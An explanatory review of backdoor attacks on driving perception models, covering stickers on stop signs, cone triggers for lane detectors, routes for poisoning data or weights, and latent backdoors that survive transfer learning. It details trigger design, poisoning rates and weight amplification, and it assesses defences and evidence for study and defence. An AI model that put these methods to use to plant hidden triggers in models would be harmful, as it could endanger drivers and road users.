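# Backdoor triggers on road signs, cones and lane markings in driving perception

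## Sign recognition, lane detection and backdoors in brief

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Many cars now use machine-learning models to read traffic signs and find the edges of the lane, and the trigger for a backdoor in these models can be a physical object. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) used a sticker on a stop sign, and *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a pair of traffic cones. A backdoored model performs about as well as one trained without a backdoor until the trigger comes into view, when it misidentifies the sign or draws the lane in the wrong place.

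### From camera frame to steering

Driving systems are traditionally built as a chain of separate modules, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes their usual order. Sensors collect data, and perception works out what is around the car. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next several seconds, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and braking commands.

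A car's front camera captures a street with a painted line on each side of the lane and a stop sign ahead. Perception reduces the frame to a sign of type "stop" at a certain place in the image and a list of points for each lane boundary. The planner receives only this data, not the image. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) connected several lane detectors to the steering code of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In their set-up, the desired path is the centre between the left and right boundaries, and the controller steers to follow it. If the detector puts the left boundary a metre too far left, the path moves half a metre left, and nothing downstream in a system this simple can catch the mistake. Real cars may have more information, since some combine the camera with radar, lidar (which measures distance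 with laser light) and detailed maps.

Some cars no longer have this chain. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced it with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, and the rest of the industry is moving the same way. Such systems are usually called "end-to-end", a broad term. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, stresses that they still have internal structure and are end-to-end because training couples their parts around the final driving behaviour. Gu and colleagues and Han and colleagues attacked stand-alone sign and lane models, so their results apply most directly to cars that still contain such modules.

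### Reading signs

Sign recognition involves finding the sign in the image and identifying its type. Some networks do both in one pass. Two-stage systems, as *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes them, first locate the sign, then classify a crop of the image around it, which takes more computation but tends to be more accurate. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) mixes the two designs, using a fast detector to find each sign and sort it into one of four broad groups (prohibitory, mandatory, danger, other), and a small second network to pick the exact type.

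Backdoor experiments on pre-cropped sign images test only how a model classifies the sign. They don't show whether a detector on a moving car would have found the sign, or at what distance.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found direct evidence of camera-based sign recognition at 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. They also found that commercial systems commonly store a detected sign's type and position until the car has passed it. An attack on such a system can make a false sign appear by succeeding once, but to hide a real sign it has to succeed at every moment when the system could register that sign. To turn a stop sign into a speed limit, an attack would seem to have to keep the car from ever registering the stop sign and also make it register the speed limit at least once.

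### Finding the lane

A lane detector outputs not a class label but geometry, usually a set of points along each lane boundary. Researchers commonly sort detectors into four families by how they produce this geometry.

Segmentation methods classify every pixel as lane line or background, and a later step groups the lane pixels into curves. They have been accurate but computationally intensive, because most of the pixels they classify are background. Row-wise classification reduces computation by dividing the image into a grid and choosing, for each row, the cell most likely to contain a given boundary. Sato and Chen cite a row-wise model that processes more than 300 frames per second, compared with 75 for a segmentation model that is less than one percentage point more accurate. However, Han and colleagues note that row-wise models can detect only a fixed set of lanes.

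Anchor-based methods start from many predefined lines and learn how far to shift each one sideways (*LanePerf*, 2025). A filter then removes duplicates. Polynomial methods output the coefficients of a curve for each boundary. They need so little computation that OpenPilot has run one on a smartphone-like device, but they are less accurate. Sato and Chen report that these methods are biased towards straight lines, which make up most of the training data.

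The grouping is a convention that varies between papers. *LanEvil* (2024) adds a fifth family, which finds key points and links them into lines, while *LanePerf* uses only three. The grouping matters less for backdoors than the fact that all of these models learn from images on which someone has marked the correct boundaries. An attacker who can alter those marks does not need to know which family the developer will choose, and Han and colleagues designed their attack on that assumption.

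### What makes a model backdoored

Gu and colleagues consider a user who has someone else train a model and accepts it only if its accuracy on a private set of test images reaches an agreed figure. They define a backdoored model as one that passes this check but, on any input containing the trigger, gives an output that differs from an honestly trained model's in the way the attacker wants. The attacker may want a specific wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). The user's check cannot expose the backdoor because the private test images do not contain the trigger.

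A backdoored network reads the sign but overrides that reading when it detects the trigger. Both functions have to fit into the weights of one ordinary network, because the user specifies the architecture and an attacker usually cannot add a second network to detect the trigger. Training on poisoned data can produce both functions in those weights.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled pictures of traffic signs, including 1,000 stop signs. An attacker takes 100 of the stop sign pictures, pastes a small yellow square on each and changes the label to "speed limit". Nothing in the training procedure marks the labels on these poisoned samples as false, so training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total error over all 10,000 pictures. A network that ignored the square could not fit both the 900 red octagons labelled "stop" and the 100 similar ones labelled "speed limit". The square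 is the only feature that reliably separates the two groups, so training pushes the weights towards treating an octagon as a stop sign unless it has a yellow square, a rule that fits all 1,000 labels.

The data don't show how the network would respond to a yellow square on a give-way sign, because all the poisoned pictures are stop signs. They also don't show how it would respond to a real square of paper that is faded or viewed at an angle. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), reports that physical triggers can be highly effective in many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

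Abbasi and colleagues give standard formulas for three numbers used to describe this kind of attack. One is the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the training set. Here it is 100 / 10,000, or 1%.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Suppose a developer tests a backdoored network on 2,000 new trigger-free images and it classifies 1,960 correctly, or 98%. If the network would have scored 98.5% without the backdoor, the backdoor has lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point, which few developers would find suspicious.

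The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the output the attacker wanted. If an attacker puts yellow squares on 200 new stop signs and the network classifies 180 as speed limits, 15 as stop signs and 5 as give-way signs, the success rate for a targeted attack is 180/200, or 90%. If any wrong answer counts, the rate is 185/200, or 92.5%, so a success rate means little without its definition. It should also be reported with the baseline success score, which is the rate for a network without the backdoor on the same 200 pictures. If that network classified four of them as speed limits, the baseline would be 2%, and the backdoor would account for 88 of the 90 percentage points in the targeted rate.

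Two variations are common. In "clean-label" attacks, described by Abbasi and colleagues, the poisoned images keep plausible labels and the attacker changes only the pixels. In attacks on lane detectors, which have no label to swap, the attacker can redraw a boundary, for instance by bending it left where the road goes right. Success is then a matter of degree, because the predicted line can land anywhere between the true boundary and the false one.

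### Backdoors and test-time attacks

A test-time attack also puts something misleading in front of the camera, but the model has not been tampered with. The attacker exploits errors it already makes, usually by computing a special pattern. In the "dirty road patch" attack that Sato and Chen describe, an optimisation procedure with full access to the lane detector's internals designs grey smudges that shift the detected lines sideways. Simpler methods sometimes work too. Sato and Chen cite an older experiment in which a few small stickers on the road led a Tesla Model S towards the adjacent lane.

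With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the object first and then has the model trained to respond to it. The object therefore needs no special pattern and can be something ordinary. Gu and colleagues point out that this freedom can make it less noticeable. Its exact form should still be rare, or it will set off the backdoor by accident and expose it.

A backdoor attacker must first gain access to the training data, the training process or the finished weights, and then get the trigger in front of a car that runs the affected model. This is much harder than a test-time attack, which requires access only to the road, and it is the main reason to be cautious about treating laboratory success rates as a measure of danger.

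Car makers, however, do not publish their models, so a test-time attacker has to design the pattern on a substitute model and hope that it works on the real one. Wang and colleagues tried 30 combinations of sign, attack method, substitute model and commercial vehicle, and only two worked, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%. A successful backdoor avoids this problem because it is already inside the target model. But the tests did not include backdoors. Wang and colleagues consider the vehicles' memory for signs one likely cause of the failures, and it could make a backdoor less effective too.

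A defence that stops test-time attacks would not necessarily stop backdoors. Gu and colleagues argue that test-time attacks exploit something like a bug, whereas a backdoored network does what neural networks are meant to do, which is to recognise a property of the input and respond to it.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

How much a misread sign or lane matters depends on whether a person is watching the road. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the six levels commonly used to describe driving automation, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at several. A display that only shows the driver the speed limit is outside the scale because it does none of the driving.

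Features up to Level 2 are driver assistance. The car may steer and brake by itself, but the person remains the driver, an arrangement that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, calls "You Drive, You Monitor". From Level 3 up, the system drives. At Level 3 a person must take over on request, while at Level 4 nobody has to, within a limited service area. Legal responsibility also shifts at Level 3. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) gives manufacturers' liability from that level up as a reason BMW and Mercedes-Benz are retreating from Level 3 and focusing on advanced Level 2 systems.

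Those systems make the distinction less clear. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised products that can drive an entire urban trip while the person behind the wheel watches, ready to intervene. Driverless services are also spreading, and in 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

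When an attentive driver is supervising the car, an attack has to take effect before the driver can correct it. Sato and Chen count an attack on lane-centring as successful only if it moves the car more than 0.735 metres sideways within 2.5 seconds. A car in the middle of a 3.6-metre motorway lane would touch the line after moving that far, and 2.5 seconds is their figure for an average driver's reaction time. Driverless taxis have nobody at the wheel to correct a slower drift, though some, such as Waymo's, have lidar and radar as well as cameras.

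## How poisoned data or weights could reach a driving model

An attacker has to get a backdoor into a driving model before a sticker or a cone can trigger it, and most research takes this step for granted. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observe in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a vast literature assumes that attackers can already modify the training data.

The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes between control of the training examples, control of their labels, and control of the model's weights or training code. These distinctions help compare the four routes a backdoor could plausibly take into a car: outside annotation firms, recordings from customers' cars, public datasets and downloaded weights.

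### What the attack studies assume

Studies of backdoors in driving perception assume attackers with very different capabilities. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add triggers to road scenes. The table compares their assumptions about the attacker with those of the stop-sign and traffic-cone studies, and with those of the web attack by Carlini and colleagues, which did not target cars.

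| Study | Who the attacker could be | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, 2017 | A company that trains the model, or someone who offers a trained model for download | Images, labels, training settings and weights | The network's architecture |
| Han and colleagues, 2022 | A data vendor or annotation firm | A small share of the images and their annotations | Nothing about the lane-detection algorithm |
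| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | Anyone who buys expired web domains | Some images, but not their captions | The public list of image addresses |
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | Anyone with access to the training set | Training images and annotations | Which lane-detection model the victim will use |

In their 2017 study, Gu and colleagues assume a malicious trainer who can do almost anything, including setting the weights by hand, as long as the finished network passes the customer's checks. They justify this assumption by the cost of training deep networks, which leads many users to pay someone else to do it. If a car maker trains its own networks, the equivalent attacker would be an employee, an intruder or a supplier that delivers a finished perception module.

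The attacker in the cone study has much less power, so success there is better evidence of what an ordinary supplier could do. Liao and colleagues use their extra knowledge to choose where the trigger goes. They take a network with the same architecture as the victim's, calculate how strongly each part of the image affects the network's error, and put the trigger where the effect is greatest. An attacker without that knowledge could still poison the data but would have to guess the best position. Liao and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier methods, but some of that gain may come from the extra access.

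The studies also differ in how much data they expect an attacker to alter. Han and colleagues needed less than 3% of the training set, while Liao and colleagues give 10% as an example of a small portion. In a set of 100,000 images, 10% is 10,000 images, which a company that supplies the whole set could alter but an outsider probably could not.

### Outside annotation firms

An annotation firm receives camera images from a developer and marks the lanes, signs and other objects in them. Han and colleagues write that developers of driving models commonly use such firms and that a malicious data vendor or annotation provider could "easily" poison a dataset. They add that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, has highlighted the threat.

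A data vendor could probably poison a driving dataset easily, because it supplies both the images and the annotations. It could paste two cones into a frame and bend the annotated lane boundary next to them. It is less clear that a firm that only annotates could do this easily. If the developer keeps its original images and takes back only the annotation coordinates, any images the firm edits never reach training, so the firm would need images that already contain the trigger.

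An annotator who can change labels but not pixels would have serious difficulty carrying out the cone attack. Its trigger is one upright cone and one fallen cone, close together in the adjacent lane near the boundary. Han and colleagues chose it partly because they could not find it in common driving datasets, so the annotator would have no images of it to mislabel. A more common trigger object would already appear in the data, but it could also set off the backdoor by accident.

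The developer's main check is to look at the annotations. Han and colleagues concede that their attack with false annotations works only if the developer cannot inspect the training samples by hand, for instance because there are too many. But a developer doesn't have to inspect all of them. If 100 images in a set of 10,000 are poisoned and a reviewer checks a random 3%, the chance that the sample includes at least one poisoned image is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. If only ten images are poisoned, the chance is about 26%.

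The reviewer also has to recognise the problem. One badly drawn boundary looks like a mistake, and it becomes suspicious only when the same mistake appears next to the same object several times. Han and colleagues also built a version that is much harder to spot, in which the images look correctly annotated until the training software shrinks them. Having a second firm annotate some of the images and comparing the results would help against false annotations but not against these altered images, because both firms would annotate what they saw before the images were shrunk.

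Bringing annotation in-house removes the outside firm but leaves the risk of a malicious employee. With automatic labelling, software proposes the labels and people correct some of them. Each annotator then writes fewer labels, and the developer can log every correction. But a flaw in the labelling model can affect every image it processes, so an attacker who could tamper with that model would not need an annotator's help.

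Han and colleagues made their remark about common practice in 2022 and gave no figures. The remark doesn't show how car makers in 2025 and 2026 divided the work between outside firms, their own staff and software, and the size of the risk depends heavily on that division.

### Data from customers' cars

A manufacturer that collects recordings from its customers' cars lets strangers influence its training data. An attacker can do this without breaking into a computer, by putting two cones on a public road and waiting for one of those cars to pass.

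The attacker usually cannot write the labels for fleet data, which makes it the hardest of the four channels to judge. Suppose the two cones stand on a right-hand bend and the attacker wants the model to detect a left-hand one. A passing car records the scene, the manufacturer selects the recording for training, and an annotator correctly marks the lane boundary as bending right. The model learns from this that lanes next to two cones are ordinary lanes, and every further recording with a correct label also works against the backdoor.

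The attacker therefore needs the manufacturer's own process to produce a false label. If software writes the labels, the attacker could try to fool it, but that would be a test-time attack on a program they have probably never seen. The program may also have an advantage over the model in the car, because it can use the whole recording, including frames from after the car has passed the cones.

Systems that learn by imitating drivers may be more exposed. They use the driver's recorded steering as the label, so an attacker who owns one of the cars could set the label by steering left at the cones. The attacker would still have to do this often enough to affect the model, and the manufacturer would have to keep the recordings. An obvious defence would be for the manufacturer to limit how much data it accepts from any one car or stretch of road.

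Another possibility is a clean-label attack, in which the attacker poisons training samples without controlling their labels. NIST considers this realistic where labelling is outside the attacker's reach. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or other external methods supply the label. Fleet data is similar, since an outsider could affect what vehicles record without controlling how it is labelled. However, NIST notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

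The existing techniques also transfer badly to a road. Han and colleagues explain that clean-label attacks on classifiers make faint changes to an image to shift its predicted class, but lane detectors have no classes. The researchers' own alternative requires precise control of the pixels in the image file, which an attacker arranging objects on a street does not have.

Research described by NIST offers a precedent for poisoning a system through data it gathers in operation. It concerns detectors of attacks on industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal. However, these detectors learn what is normal from the readings themselves, whereas a lane detector learns from boundaries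 that a person or software has marked.

Poisoning a driving model would be easier if cars did some of the training. In federated learning, each participant trains a local copy of a model and sends back changes to its weights instead of raw data. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which one malicious participant uses these updates to plant a backdoor in the shared model, and others that spread the trigger pattern across several participants to make it less visible. Someone who had taken control of a car's computer could then bypass the labelling problem.

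Han et al. and Liao et al. insert their poisoned samples directly into a dataset, so their success rates cannot show whether a staged scene would get through a manufacturer's selection and labelling. To test that, a researcher would need access to a real fleet pipeline, including its rules for which recordings to keep.

### Public datasets

Carlini and colleagues asked whether an outsider with little money could alter a dataset that other people would then train on. Many large datasets of captioned images are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the domains expire, and whoever buys one can serve a different picture at the old address.

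The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. They bought some expired domains and logged the requests, but served no poisoned content. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads of the affected datasets that they could have poisoned.

An attacker who buys a domain can replace its images but not their captions, so they have to find captions that already suit the attack. To teach a model that a stop sign with a yellow square is a speed limit sign, they would look for addresses captioned "speed limit" and replace the pictures there with marked stop signs. Carlini and colleagues applied this principle to a local copy of LAION-400M. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, the trained model misclassified a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. These attacks targeted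 particular images and used no trigger, so the result does not show that a physical backdoor would work at such a low poisoning rate.

Cryptographic hashes can prevent this substitution. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one pixel changes. If the dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, a user can discard every download that does not match. This also discards legitimate images that websites have resized or re-encoded. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed noticeably within a year of its release, and a strict check would reject all of them.

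The researchers warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they examined, and six adopted the recommended integrity checks. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper still had no hashes for their content. Published hashes help only if the download software checks them. Two older face datasets had included hashes for years, but nearly all third-party download tools for those datasets did not check them.

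Most driving datasets are fixed collections of images that users normally download as files, not lists of web links, so an attacker cannot replace images by buying expired domains. Examples include GTSRB, a German set of cropped traffic-sign images, and the lane datasets TuSimple and CULane. An attacker would have to alter the files where they are stored or get developers to use a doctored copy from elsewhere. The attacker could then change both pixels and annotations, but comparing the files with the publisher's original would expose the changes, unless the original was already poisoned.

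Public road datasets are essential to research on backdoors, but this is weak evidence of how much production models depend on them. Data from web-scale collections could also affect a car indirectly, if a manufacturer built its perception system on a general-purpose vision model that someone else had trained on that data.

### Downloaded weights

Transfer learning means reusing a trained model for a new task by retraining all or part of it on new data. It saves time and computation, but the developer inherits weights without seeing how they were produced. An attacker who supplies the weights needs no access to the developer's images or labels. The backdoor must survive the retraining, which Gu and colleagues showed is possible.

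They also found that the most popular source of such models in 2017 was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page that listed 39 models. Each entry typically linked to a short description with a download address and a hash, and the weights were usually on another server. An attacker could edit the wiki to point to a backdoored model, break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file during an unencrypted download.

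Gu and colleagues found 22 model descriptions without a hash. For one well-known model, the published hash did not match the file, probably because someone had updated the weights but not the hash. None of the 24 comments on the model's page mentioned the mismatch. The authors concluded that users would be unlikely to notice tampering even when it made the hash invalid. They recommended digital signatures, which let users verify both who published a file and whether it has changed.

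A model file can pass hash and signature checks and still contain a backdoor, because its publisher may be the attacker or may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Abbasi and colleagues note that tampering with weights may leave no clear trace in the training data, so a developer who has carefully cleaned its dataset could still install a backdoored model. They recommend recording where each model came from and examining its weights directly.

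Testing for a backdoor can be difficult even when the developer has the complete model. El Periódico's *Un “punto ciego” de la IA podría permitir a ciberdelincuentes secuestrar vehículos* (2026) describes VillainNet, an attack by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology on "supernets", large networks that contain many smaller ones so that a system can switch to whichever suits the task. The researchers poisoned the training so that only one small network carried the backdoor. It succeeded close to 99% of the time once activated, but tests of the other small networks would not have found it. According to the newspaper, checking for such a backdoor could make a security audit up to 66 times more expensive. The article also warns that attackers could take remote control of cars, which is a much larger claim than a hidden response to certain road conditions.

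NIST wrote in 2025 that organisations increasingly rely on pre-trained models, which may make them more vulnerable. This was about organisations in general, and car makers may rely on outside weights more or less than others. Security teams in other fields already treat poisoned weights as a practical concern. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models could make AI coding agents run an attacker's code.

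Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models and datasets, suffered a break-in in July 2026. On 16 July, the company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

### Evidence of real poisoning

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning the training data of a production driving system. VillainNet and the attacks on signs and lanes are all research demonstrations.

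Carlini and colleagues looked for real attacks on web datasets, which are much easier for outsiders to examine than a car maker's private data. They searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. In a collection of about three million images, they found one suspicious domain, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. No domain in LAION-400M met both criteria. Their method would have missed other kinds of tampering, and they searched before their paper had made the technique widely known.

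The lack of known cases in driving is weaker evidence, because ordinary tests miss backdoors and even a crash might not expose one. If a car with a backdoored model misread a sign with a trigger sticker on it, investigators would probably see an ordinary perception error unless they had a reason to suspect the sticker. Even then, they would need the model, and perhaps its training data, to show that someone had planted the response.

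Backdoor attacks on driving models may be rare. The attacker has to act months or years in advance and hope that the backdoor survives every later round of training. Someone who only wants to cause a crash has simpler options, such as removing a stop sign. A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants one prepared trigger to work on many cars or the result to look like an accident.

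## The sticker on the stop sign and its survival through transfer learning

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether a malicious trainer could give a traffic-sign detector a hidden response to a sticker, and whether that response would survive if a customer retrained the network for another country's signs. Later researchers made the inherited backdoor more precise and planted similar ones in general-purpose image models. Nearly all of this evidence comes from digitally edited pictures.

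Gu and colleagues first attacked a network that reads handwritten digits. They added copies of digit images to the training set, each with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label, and repeated this for all 90 combinations of true digit and false label. In every case the network misread at least 99.9% of new triggered digits as intended, while its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Road signs are harder to attack this way because a sign and any sticker on it appear at many sizes and angles, whereas the bright pixel was always in the same place.

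### The stop-sign experiment

For signs, the researchers used Faster R-CNN, then a state-of-the-art object detector, and the attack left its design unchanged. The detector's convolutional layers slide small filters across the image to produce a map of visual features. A small network uses this map to propose regions that might contain a sign. Fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, then classify each region as a type of sign or as not a sign.

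The dataset had 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with a labelled box around each sign. The labels covered many types of sign, but the detector learned only three broad classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Because the detector did not learn to tell a limit of 25 from a limit of 65, the results don't show how fast a car would drive if its detector were fooled.

The triggers were a plain yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers digitally pasted them onto the lower part of the signs in copies of the training images, using the box around each sign to position and scale the sticker. The boxes did not include the sign's angle, so the sticker appeared to face the camera even when the sign was seen from the side.

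For each sticker, they trained one network on a targeted attack, in which stickered stop signs were labeled "speed limit", and another on an untargeted attack, in which any stickered sign was given a random wrong label. They do not give the poisoning rate for these six networks. In the digit experiment a rate of 10% was enough, and a trainer who controls the whole process has little reason to keep the rate low.

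The table gives the results of the targeted attack. The last column is the attack success rate, which here is the share of stop signs with stickers that the network classified as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
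| Backdoored, bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues conclude that the backdoored networks are about as accurate on clean images as the network without a backdoor and would pass a validation test. This is convincing for the yellow square and the flower, but less so for the bomb, which lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on average and by 12 points on speed-limit signs. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have rejected the bomb network. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in all three networks, perhaps because training on octagons labelled "speed limit" made the class harder to learn.

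A sticker also covers part of the sign, so it can cause mistakes without any backdoor. In the untargeted test with the yellow square, the accuracy of the network without a backdoor fell from 90.0% on clean signs to 82.0% on stickered ones, while the backdoored network classified only 1.3% of stickered signs correctly. If any wrong answer counts as a success, the attack success rate was 98.7%, compared with 18.0% for the network without a backdoor, so the backdoor accounts for about 81 percentage points of that rate.

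The targeted attack has no reported baseline, but the untargeted test gives an upper bound. The honest network classified 81.3% of stop signs with a yellow square correctly, so it cannot have classified more than 18.7% of them as speed limits. At least 71 of the 90 points in the yellow-square result must come from the backdoor. The figure is probably higher, since some of the honest network's errors would have been missed detections or stop signs classified as warning signs.

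The only physical test used a single photograph. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, took a picture and ran the backdoored network on it. The network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, which is its score for that one image, not a success rate. The test shows that a real piece of paper can set off a backdoor learned from pasted yellow squares, but not how reliably or from what distance. Other researchers have since tested triggers on real signs more thoroughly.

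### Neurons that respond to the sticker

Gu and colleagues also looked for the parts of the networks that detect the trigger. They found first-layer filters dedicated to it in the digit networks but not in the sign networks. They suggest that the sign networks may have built up a sticker detector over several layers because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles.

The researchers averaged the activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer over clean images and over stickered images, then compared the two averages. Three groups of neurons were active only when the sticker was present, which is evidence that the network contained a sticker detector. The sticker had no visible effect on the other neurons in the layer.

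These trigger neurons are an obvious target for a defender. A later defence, fine-pruning, deletes neurons that contribute little on clean images. The trigger neurons are also useful to an attacker, because developers who reuse a trained network often keep the part that contains them.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

In the transfer-learning test, a user downloads the backdoored US network to build a detector for Swedish signs. The Swedish dataset has five classes (information, mandatory, prohibitory, warning and other), so the user gives the final layer five outputs instead of three. The user then retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images and keeps the weights of the convolutional layers fixed. This approach was popular because convolutional layers were thought to extract shapes that are useful for any similar task.

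The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly. A network built the same way from the backdoor-free US detector classified 72.7% correctly, so a user comparing the two would have preferred the backdoored one. On stickered Swedish signs, the backdoored network's accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points to 61.6%. The backdoor-free network's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points to 70.2%, so most of the damage comes from the backdoor.

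The averages combine classes with very different results. On mandatory signs, the sticker lowered the backdoored network's score by 22.3 points and the honest network's by 4.8. On warning signs, the losses were 22.6 and 17.3 points, so most of the backdoored network's loss there seems to come from the sticker covering part of the sign. Some of these differences may be noise, since the researchers report only one network of each kind.

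The backdoor survived because the trigger neurons were in the frozen layers. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons fired when they showed stickered signs to the Swedish network. The attacker's chosen label did not survive, and the way neural networks learn suggests why. In ordinary training by gradient descent, the change to a weight w that connects neuron j in the frozen layers to neuron i in the new ones is

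Δw = −η · δ · a

where a is the activation of neuron j, δ measures how the error depends on the input to neuron i, and η is the learning rate. On clean Swedish signs the trigger neurons are almost silent, so a is close to zero and Δw is too. The weights leading out of the trigger neurons therefore stay close to the random values they had before retraining.

When a sticker appears, the trigger neurons fire strongly through these untrained connections and change the new layers' outputs in arbitrary ways, which sometimes changes the answer. The connection that turned a stickered sign into a particular wrong label was in the fully connected layers, which the user has replaced. The attacker can therefore make the Swedish detector less reliable but cannot make it read a chosen sign as a speed limit.

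### The 25% drop

The abstract of the 2017 paper reports a larger effect, an average drop in accuracy of 25% when the trigger is present. That figure comes from a different set of tests, in which the researchers strengthened the attack. Before handing over the US network, they multiplied the weights feeding into the trigger neurons by a factor k so that these neurons would activate more strongly. They then repeated the Swedish retraining for several values of k.

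| Factor k | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on stickered signs | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3% | 40.5% | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| 70 | 60.8% | 32.8% | 28.0 |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Gu and colleagues single out an amplification factor of k = 20 and describe its effect as a 25% drop in accuracy on triggered images in return for a 3% drop on clean ones. The 25% matches the difference between the honest network's 70.2% accuracy on stickered signs and the amplified network's 45.1%. Without amplification, the difference is 8.6 points. The abstract mentions neither the amplification nor the comparison with a different network, so a reader could easily take 25% as the effect an inherited backdoor has on its own.

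The 3% drop in accuracy on clean signs is harder to reproduce. At k = 20, the network classified 68.3% of clean signs correctly, which is 4.4 percentage points below the backdoor-free Swedish network and 6.6 points below the unamplified backdoored one.

Amplifying the trigger neurons steadily lowers accuracy on clean signs. This suggests that the neurons respond slightly to some ordinary signs, because amplifying them should have no effect if they are completely inactive. Averages over many images could hide such a response. The loss of accuracy also limits how much an attacker can amplify the neurons. Above k = 50 the gap barely grows, and a network with 59.4% accuracy would look poor beside a backdoor-free one with 72.7%. A factor of 10 might suit an attacker better than 20, because it leaves clean accuracy only 1.4 points below the backdoor-free network's and still gives a gap of 21.6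 points.

### Latent backdoors

Random errors are of limited use to an attacker who wants a car to make one particular mistake. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a "latent" backdoor that still produces the attacker's chosen label after transfer learning. They call the original network the teacher and the retrained one the student. The teacher does not need to include the chosen label.

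An ordinary backdoor ties the trigger to one of the network's outputs, and transfer learning replaces those outputs. A latent backdoor instead ties the trigger to an internal representation, the pattern of activations that a certain kind of object produces at some layer K. Suppose the attacker has a teacher model trained on German signs and expects someone to adapt it to read US signs. The attacker wants the adapted model to read any sign with the trigger as a US stop sign.

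The attacker first retrains the teacher on pictures of US stop signs and other signs, so that it forms a clear internal representation of the stop sign. The next step is to compute a pattern for a small square such that any sign with that square on it produces activations at layer K close to those of a stop sign. The attacker then adjusts the teacher's weights to make the match closer, by minimising

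ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(F_K(x with trigger), φ)

Here ℓ is the classification error on a clean image x with label y, F_K is the output of layer K, and φ is the typical output of that layer for a stop sign. D measures the difference between F_K and φ, and λ weights that difference. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the US stop sign from the list of classes, and publishes the teacher with advice to freeze at least the first K layers.

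The victim completes the backdoor by following this advice. During retraining on US signs, the student learns to associate a certain pattern of activations at layer K with "stop", the attacker's chosen label. The trigger produces nearly the same pattern, and the later layers receive no other input, so they give nearly the same output whatever they have learned. In the Swedish test, by contrast, retraining never gave a meaning to the signal the sticker produced.

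In the sign experiment, the teacher had eight layers and was trained on GTSRB, a German traffic sign benchmark. The student kept the first six layers and retrained the last two on about 3,650 images of 17 US sign types. With 50 images of the target class, the student assigned every triggered image to that class, an attack success rate of 100%. Its accuracy on clean images was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a student whose teacher had no backdoor. With only one image of the target class, the attack success rate averaged 70.1% over 20 runs.

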